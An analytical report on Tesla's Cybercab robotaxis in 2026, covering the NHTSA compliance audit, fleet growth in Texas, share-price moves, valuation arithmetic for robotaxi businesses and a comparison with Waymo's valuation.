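Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, went through a similar dispute after it certified its own vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals in 2022 and NHTSA opened an investigation. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted about two years, until Zoox agreed to ask for an exemption. NHTSA granted one in the summer of 2026, but federal law caps such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla would register nearly twice that many Cybercabs in a year at its autumn pace, and Musk plans several hundred times as many.

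### What an adverse finding could do

If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab didn't comply, Tesla would have to fix the cars, win an exemption or stop using them until the rules changed. Losing the Cybercabs would shrink its registered fleet in Texas from 1,958 cars to 734, all Model Ys, a little over half of Waymo's 1,321. Tesla has built test Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals, so a fix is physically possible, but it would make the car more expensive and much less simple.

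A finding could also affect Tesla's authorization in Texas. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists a driving system that complies with federal law among the conditions. It isn't clear whether a missing brake pedal would count against the driving system, and the state might wait for NHTSA.

NHTSA seems unlikely to order the cars off the road soon. Its leaders want more driverless cars, and Tesla's Lars Moravy told investors that "we have a partner there". In September the agency said it hoped to finish its new rules in the coming months, though it later gave the public another 30 days to comment on the brake proposal. If a dispute lasted as long as Zoox's, the old brake rule would probably be replaced before the dispute ended. But NHTSA would still have to issue new rules for mirrors and other controls, and a rule that takes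 effect in 2027 would not automatically make a certificate from 2026 valid.

So far the audit hasn't slowed Tesla down. The company has registered more than a thousand Cybercabs since the audit began, so more cars would be affected if NHTSA ruled against it. Waymo avoids this issue as long as its cars keep their manual controls. But its Ojai has a removable steering wheel, so Waymo may want the same rules changed.

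### Customers' own cars

Tesla said in October 2026 that customers would be able to add their own cars to the Robotaxi service in 2027. If they can, the cost of vehicles will hardly matter to Tesla, because its customers will have paid for them. One percent of the 1.66 million cars that analysts expected Tesla to sell in 2025 would be 16,600, about four times Waymo's fleet in September 2026.

Most of those cars can't yet drive without supervision. The Cybercab runs on a modified computer that Tesla doesn't offer in customers' cars, so software that works in a robotaxi may need changes before it can drive a private Model Y unsupervised. The Texas law would also require someone to hold the authorization, list each car and insure it for commercial use. Tesla could do this for its customers, but it would then be certifying thousands of cars whose cleaning and repair it doesn't control.

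Selling Cybercabs to private owners raises further problems. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to deliver the first ones to customers by the end of 2026, while the audit is still running. Buyers could end up with a car that federal rules don't allow on the road. The Cybercab also accepts only fast direct-current charging and can't use an ordinary home charger, so it suits a company with a depot better than a private owner.

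Tesla would still have to provide the remote help. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per agent, 16,600 cars would need about 390 agents on duty at any moment. At 10 cars per agent, they would need 1,660. To cover shifts around the clock, Tesla would have to hire more than four people for each agent on duty.

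## Whether the fleet can justify Tesla's share price

Tesla's shares closed at a record $489.88 in December 2025, when the company had about 30 robotaxis in Austin. On December 7, 2026, the shares traded at about $360, although Tesla had nearly 2,000 driverless cars on the Texas list. Neither fleet could earn enough to justify a company value of well over $1 trillion. Investors are paying for profits they expect years from now. Those profits depend on how big the robotaxi market becomes, what share of it Tesla wins and how much of each fare it keeps, and the fleet's growth in 2026 is weak evidence about all three.

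### The share price from December 2025 to December 2026

Tesla's shares closed at a record $489.88 on Tuesday, December 16, 2025. MSNBC's *Tesla stock closes at record as investors rally around Musk's robotaxi hype* reports that they rose 3.1% that day and passed the previous record close of $479.86. Transport Topics' *Tesla Share Price Nears Record High as AI Hopes Fuel Rally* had them on course for a record on Monday, but Tuesday's rise implies a Monday close of about $475. The shares had more than doubled since April. Transport Topics attributed the rally to enthusiasm for Musk's plans in AI and robotics, and noted that analysts were warning of slowing car sales and bubble-like conditions.

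The shares rose a little higher during trading on December 22, to at least $493.83. *Tesla Stock Poised for Even More Record Highs* (Schaeffer's Research, 2025) attributed part of the rise to the San Francisco blackout that had stopped Waymo's cars. Musk wrote that the blackout had not affected Tesla's Robotaxis, but those cars had people at the wheel, so this did not show how a driverless Tesla would have performed.

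Tesla's shares fell 14.5% to $319.69 on July 23, 2026, the day after executives explained the slow robotaxi rollout to investors, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Delivered More Cars Than Any Q2 Ever* (2026). The fall erased $214.5 billion, Tesla's largest one-day loss in dollars up to then. The robotaxi rollout was only part of the reason. Tesla had just delivered more cars than in any previous second quarter, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 16.8%, below the 19.4% analysts had expected.

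The shares set no record in the autumn either. On November 2 they reached $413.93, their highest since mid-July (每日经济新闻, *特斯拉股价上涨3.5% 创7月中旬以来新高*, 2026). Four days later they closed at $358.22. On November 9 they were back at about $378 (Hupp, *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Jumps 5.5%*, 2026). Tesla's fleet passed Waymo's on the Texas registry the next day, after a week in which the shares had fallen about 9%.

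In December, Tesla's shares fell after merger talks with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, ended. Hopes for the deal had helped lift the shares nearly 10% in two months. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing dated December 7, Tesla said the two sides couldn't agree on terms, including valuation. The shares fell 12% that day, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026). The drop more than cancelled the two-month gain, even though Tesla's registered fleet in Texas had more than doubled since late October.

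| Date | Share price | Tesla's fleet at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2025 | $489.88, record close | About 30 supervised cars sighted in Austin |
| July 22, 2026 | about $374 | 175 registered in Texas |
| July 23, 2026 | $319.69 | 175 registered in Texas |
| August 28, 2026 | $348.75 | About 420 registered in Texas |
| November 2, 2026 | $413.93 during trading | Between 811 and 1,302 registered in Texas |
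| November 6, 2026 | $358.22 | Just under 1,302 registered in Texas |
| December 4, 2026 | about $409 | 1,958 registered in Texas |
| December 7, 2026 | about $360 during trading | 1,958 registered in Texas |

The table shows that anyone who bought at the record price because of a fleet of 30 cars, and correctly expected many more, had still lost about a quarter of their money a year later. It doesn't prove that investors ignored the fleet. They may have expected the autumn's growth and paid for it in advance, and Reuters notes that they had become more pessimistic about AI in recent weeks.

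Comparisons over this period should use Tesla's share price rather than its total value, because the number of shares rose. Tesla was worth $1.63 trillion at its record close in December 2025 and $1.64 trillion on November 2, 2026, but each share cost 16% less on the later date. Dividing value by price gives about 3.33 billion shares in December 2025 and 3.96 billion in November 2026, an increase of 19%. The dollar loss in July also implies the larger number, so the increase had happened by then.

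### Why a few dozen cars could sit beside $1.5 trillion

On July 22, 2026, Tesla was worth about $1.48 trillion. Its unsupervised fleet gave an estimated 4,000 rides a week that month. At the average San Francisco fare of $8.17, those rides would bring in $1.7 million a year, about as much as Tesla's other businesses took in every eight minutes.

There is no contradiction in this, because a share is a claim on all of a company's future profit. Investors discount profits that are far off, since they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. If they want 10% a year, then:

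value today = future profit ÷ 1.10^(years until it arrives)

A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $39 now. A business with no profit today can therefore be worth a great deal if its later profits are large enough.

Tesla's future profits would have to be very large to justify its share price. The company earned $1.11 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $4.4 billion a year at that rate. On December 4, investors valued it at $1.62 trillion, about 365 times that annual profit. Suppose that in ten years Tesla is a mature company and investors value it at 25 times its yearly profit, a generous but ordinary multiple. For shareholders to have earned 10% a year, Tesla would need to be worth $4.2 trillion by then and earn about $168 billion a year, 38 times what it earns now.

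Investors don't have to think this likely. If they saw a 20% chance that Tesla was worth $6 trillion in today's money and an 80% chance that it was worth $500 billion, the average would be $1.6 trillion. A price like that can be reasonable even though the most probable outcome is a heavy loss, but small changes in the odds move it a lot. Cutting the chance of success from 20% to 16% would lower the average by 14%, about as much as the shares fell on July 23. The probabilities are invented, but they show how a disappointing earnings call could lower Tesla's market value by $200 billion without any change in what its cars earned.

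This is also why many critics proved little when they compared Tesla's 30 cars with its record share price in December 2025. The number of cars was evidence of how likely Tesla was to succeed and how long that might take, but not of how much success would be worth.

### How large the market could be

Supporters have variously forecast Tesla's share price, robotaxi revenue and the price per mile. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the shares could reach $800 in 2026, Gizmodo reported just after Christmas 2025. That was 63% above the record close, but in early December 2026 the shares were below $400. Musk has predicted that driverless taxis will generate trillions of dollars in revenue. ARK's Tasha Keeney forecast a price of 25 cents a mile.

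HSBC analyst Michael Tyndall said that for robotaxi revenue to reach even hundreds of billions of dollars, many people would have to give up their own cars and ride in taxis, which he thought unlikely anytime soon.

Some arithmetic supports Tyndall. If 30,000 to 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, at about one death per 100 million miles, then Americans drive 3 to 4 trillion miles a year. At $2.73 a mile, the Tesla fare that Juurikas cited, a $300 billion market would require only 110 billion paid miles, about 3% of that driving. But few people would give up a car at that price, because someone who travels 12,000 miles a year would pay nearly $33,000, more than the target price of a Cybercab.

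At Keeney's 25 cents a mile, the same person would pay $3,000 a year, and giving up the car starts to look sensible. But at that fare, revenue of $300 billion would take 1.2 trillion miles, or 30% to 40% of all American driving, and $2 trillion would take 8 trillion miles, at least twice as much as Americans drive. Fares low enough to replace private cars bring in little per mile, so Musk's trillions would require either most of the world's drivers at those fares or prices well above Keeney's.

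Tyndall's objection is about timing as well as size. At a 10% discount rate, a profit that arrives in 15 years instead of ten is worth 38% less today. People replace cars slowly, and many would want robotaxis to turn up reliably for some years before they sold their own. Tesla's waiting times in 2026 would not have persuaded many of them.

### Two ways to value a robotaxi business

Supporters often start from the number of cars Tesla could build. Gary Black calls this the capacity-driven approach:

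value = number of cars × yearly profit per car × multiple of profit

He prefers to start from the market. The total addressable market is the yearly revenue available to all sellers of a service together, and the margin is the part of revenue that a company keeps as profit:

value = total addressable market × market share × margin × multiple of profit

In September 2025 Black wrote that the first approach overstates the value of Tesla's robotaxi business by three to five times, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Tesla Robotaxi Valuation Overstated* (2025). He expected Tesla to achieve unsupervised driving but added that "so will a handful of others".

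The same hypothetical business can go through both formulas. Most of the inputs come from the operating figures of 2026, and the rest are assumptions:

- Tesla has a million robotaxis, each driving 1,110 miles a week, Waymo's average in the spring of 2026. (Tesla's own cars drove at most 688.)
- Cars are empty for 44% of their miles, as Abdelhalim found for Waymo.
- Passengers pay $2.73 a mile, and each mile driven costs Tesla 81 cents, Morgan Stanley's estimate.
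- Investors pay 25 times yearly profit, and tax is left out. This is an assumption.
- The business takes ten years to reach this size, and investors want 10% a year. This is also an assumption.

Each car then drives about 57,700 miles a year and takes in $88,200. It costs $46,800 to run, which leaves $41,500. A million cars earn $41.5 billion a year, so the business will be worth just over $1 trillion once it exists, which is equivalent to about $400 billion today.

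The market formula is the same calculation arranged differently, so it gives the same answer given consistent inputs. A million cars take in $88 billion, or 29% of a $300 billion market. With a 47% margin, the formula also gives $400 billion. Black and the supporters differ in which numbers they have to defend. An analyst using the capacity method can easily add another million cars without considering who will ride in them, or what will happen to the fare when Waymo has added a million too. The market method requires the analyst to state a market share, so a bold assumption, such as a 90% share, is easy to see.

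Changing only the share and the margin, and keeping the $300 billion market, gives these values today for Tesla's robotaxi business:

| Tesla's share of the market | 10% margin | 20% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $29 billion | $58 billion | $116 billion |
| 25% | $72 billion | $145 billion | $289 billion |
| 60% | $174 billion | $347 billion | $694 billion |

The highest value in the table is 24 times the lowest, and nobody can rule out either on present evidence. Even the highest is only 43% of Tesla's $1.62 trillion value on December 4. To justify that value with robotaxis alone, Tesla would need a $700 billion market if it had a 60% share and a 40% margin, or a $3.4 trillion market if it had a 25% share and a 20% margin. Unless Tesla dominates the market, justifying its share price therefore requires either something like Musk's forecast of trillions to come true or another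 business to supply the value.

### Whether autonomy becomes a commodity

Black bases his lower figures on competition. In August 2026 he wrote that Wall Street analysts expect Tesla to achieve unsupervised driving at about the same time as several rivals, so the technology will "quickly become a commodity", a product that customers choose by price because one supplier's is as good as another's. Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism Comes Down to Market* (2026) reports that he was answering a Tesla supporter who thought analysts would have to raise their price targets sharply once robotaxi profits became undeniable. Black replied that analysts already use profit forecasts. Analysts set lower targets than enthusiasts because they assume a smaller market share.

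The worked example allows a rough check of Black's ratio. In a commodity market, rivals undercut one another until the fare barely covers the costs of the most expensive company that passengers still need. Suppose that company is Waymo, whose costs Morgan Stanley expected to fall to between 99 cents and $1.08 a mile with its newer vehicles. Tesla, with costs of 81 cents a mile, would then earn only the difference of 18 to 27 cents, or $10,400 to $15,600 per car per year instead of $41,500. The value of the business would fall by a factor of 2.7 to 4, close to Black's three to five.

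Tesla's supporters reasonably reply that commodity producers with the lowest costs can still make a lot of money. If Tesla met its target of under 30 cents a mile for the Cybercab and fares still had to cover Waymo's costs, each car would earn around $40,000 or more, almost as much as in the original estimate. Tesla's profits therefore depend largely on whether it meets that target and whether another company, perhaps one with cheap Chinese cars, gets its costs nearly as low.

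The number of rivals also matters. According to Black, by September 2026 Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide together completed more than a million paid driverless rides a week. Benzinga's *Gary Black Warns Tesla Risks Falling Behind in the Self-Driving Race* (2026) reports his conclusion that unsupervised driving was "becoming table stakes", the minimum needed to compete. Those rides show that Tesla has no monopoly on the technology. They are weaker evidence that the technology is a commodity, since Waymo provided about half of them and most American cities still have one driverless service or none.

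Black also argued in September that falling profit forecasts had crushed Tesla's shares that year. Analysts then expected the company to earn $3.14 a share in 2028, 28% less than they had expected 12 months earlier. The shares had fallen about 20% since the start of 2026, but they had risen nearly 6% over the 12 months, so investors were paying almost 50% more for each dollar of expected 2028 profit than a year earlier. At $355.80, the share price was 113 times expected 2028 profit per share, which means most of the profit investors hoped for lay after 2028.

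His valuation has predicted the share price poorly in the short run. In May 2025, when he already thought competition with Uber and Lyft might keep Tesla from making money on rides for years, he set a target of $310 a share. Benzinga's *Tesla Robotaxi Hopes Dashed By Uber, Lyft* reports that he based his case for owning the stock on car sales, which he expected to reach 5 million a year by 2030. Seven months later the shares were 58% above his target. In July 2026 they fell to within 4% of it before recovering.

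Black's forecast of 5 million car sales in 2030 isn't especially cautious either. Tesla delivered 480,126 cars in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of 1.9 million a year, and deliveries would have to grow by about 27% a year to reach his figure. He has called it preposterous that some small investors once expected 20 million.

### Cars, energy and robots

Cars still provide most of Tesla's revenue and, as Reuters notes, most of its cash. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $28.24 billion. Car sales and related income made up 73% of that, energy products such as solar panels and batteries 11%, and services, which include Full Self-Driving subscriptions, 16%. Tesla doesn't report robotaxi revenue separately.

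At 25 times current profit, the businesses Tesla had in that quarter would be worth about $111 billion, or 7% of the company's value on December 4. This estimate is probably too low, because spending on AI and other research reduced Tesla's profit, and much of that spending is for products it doesn't sell yet. Tesla would earn more from its cars if it stopped developing robotaxis and robots. But even four times $111 billion would be only a little over a quarter of the company's value.

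The rest has to come from robotaxis, from faster growth in the existing businesses, or from Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. Because of Optimus, nobody can tell from the share price what investors think of the robotaxi fleet. An investor who thinks Waymo will win the taxi market can still buy Tesla shares for the robots. When Gil Luria of the investment firm DA Davidson told Reuters what Tesla could now concentrate on without a merger, he mentioned cars and Optimus but not robotaxis.

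The end of the merger talks makes robotaxis more important to justifying Tesla's share price. Lucinda Guthrie, who heads the financial news service Mergermarket, said that Tesla's board must now prove that the company's prospects alone are as good as they would have been in a merger. Because the talks broke down partly over valuation, even committees with access to both companies' plans could not agree on what those prospects were worth. The filing doesn't reveal which company's value they disagreed about.

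### The million robotaxis in Musk's pay award

Musk cannot collect all of a pay package worth up to $1 trillion unless Tesla deploys at least a million robotaxis, according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo takes this as a sign that he intends to put about that many on the road.

Tesla's 1,958 registered cars in Texas are about 0.2% of a million. How long it would take to reach a million depends almost entirely on how one extends the trend. From early September to early December, the number of registered cars grew by about 117 a week, or about 12% a week. Tesla would need more than 160 years at the first rate and just over a year at the second. Neither is a serious forecast, because a factory can build more than 117 cars a week, and a million in a year would take more than half of all the cars Tesla now makes.

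Like the capacity method of valuation, the milestone measures the number of cars, not their earnings. In the example, a million robotaxis would be worth just over $1 trillion at today's fares, but $260 billion to $390 billion if competition pushed fares down to Waymo's costs. Tesla could reach the milestone in either case, though shareholders would do much better if fares stayed at today's level.

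### What investors pay for Waymo

Waymo's valuation is the nearest thing to a market price for a robotaxi business alone. In February 2026 the company raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). New investors led the round, but Bloomberg had reported that Waymo's parent, Alphabet, would supply $13 billion. If so, outsiders put in only about $3 billion, and the valuation is a less independent judgment than the price of a widely traded share.

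A newer valuation of about $140 billion comes from early-stage talks in early December to let Waymo employees sell about $500 million of shares, according to 东方财富网's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026). The terms could change.

At $140 billion, Waymo would be worth less than a tenth of what Tesla was worth on December 4, although Waymo drove about seven times as many driverless miles in the latest national comparison. If Tesla's robotaxi business were worth as much as Waymo, and its existing businesses were worth $111 billion, about $1.37 trillion of Tesla's value would still be unexplained. Tesla's shareholders must therefore expect its robotaxis to become far more valuable than Waymo's investors expect Waymo to be, or expect a great deal from Optimus.

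Tesla's shareholders might have reasons to value its robotaxi business above Waymo's. Tesla builds its own cars, hopes to run them for much less than Waymo does, and could one day add cars its customers have paid for. Waymo's investors may also be too cautious. But if Tesla's shareholders are counting on it to dominate the robotaxi market, the two groups can't both be right, because Waymo would then be badly overpriced at $140 billion.

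Waymo's valuation also depends on future growth. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo's February valuation of $126 billion was about 85 times the whole division's yearly revenue at that rate. Tesla's value on December 4 was only about 14 times its yearly revenue, because it sells so many cars. Waymo's valuation works out to $31.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 vehicles, which cost at most about $200,000 each.

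Waymo's backers seem to be paying for a much larger fleet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Waymo will pay for some of them with its first loan, $5 billion led by the investment firms PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). The additional 16,000 cars would cost $1.2 billion at Black's estimate of $75,000 for an Ojai, or $2 billion at Morgan Stanley's $125,000, so the loan would more than cover them. If Waymo can borrow that much while it is still losing money, Tesla can't count on it running out of cash before the two companies compete seriously for passengers.
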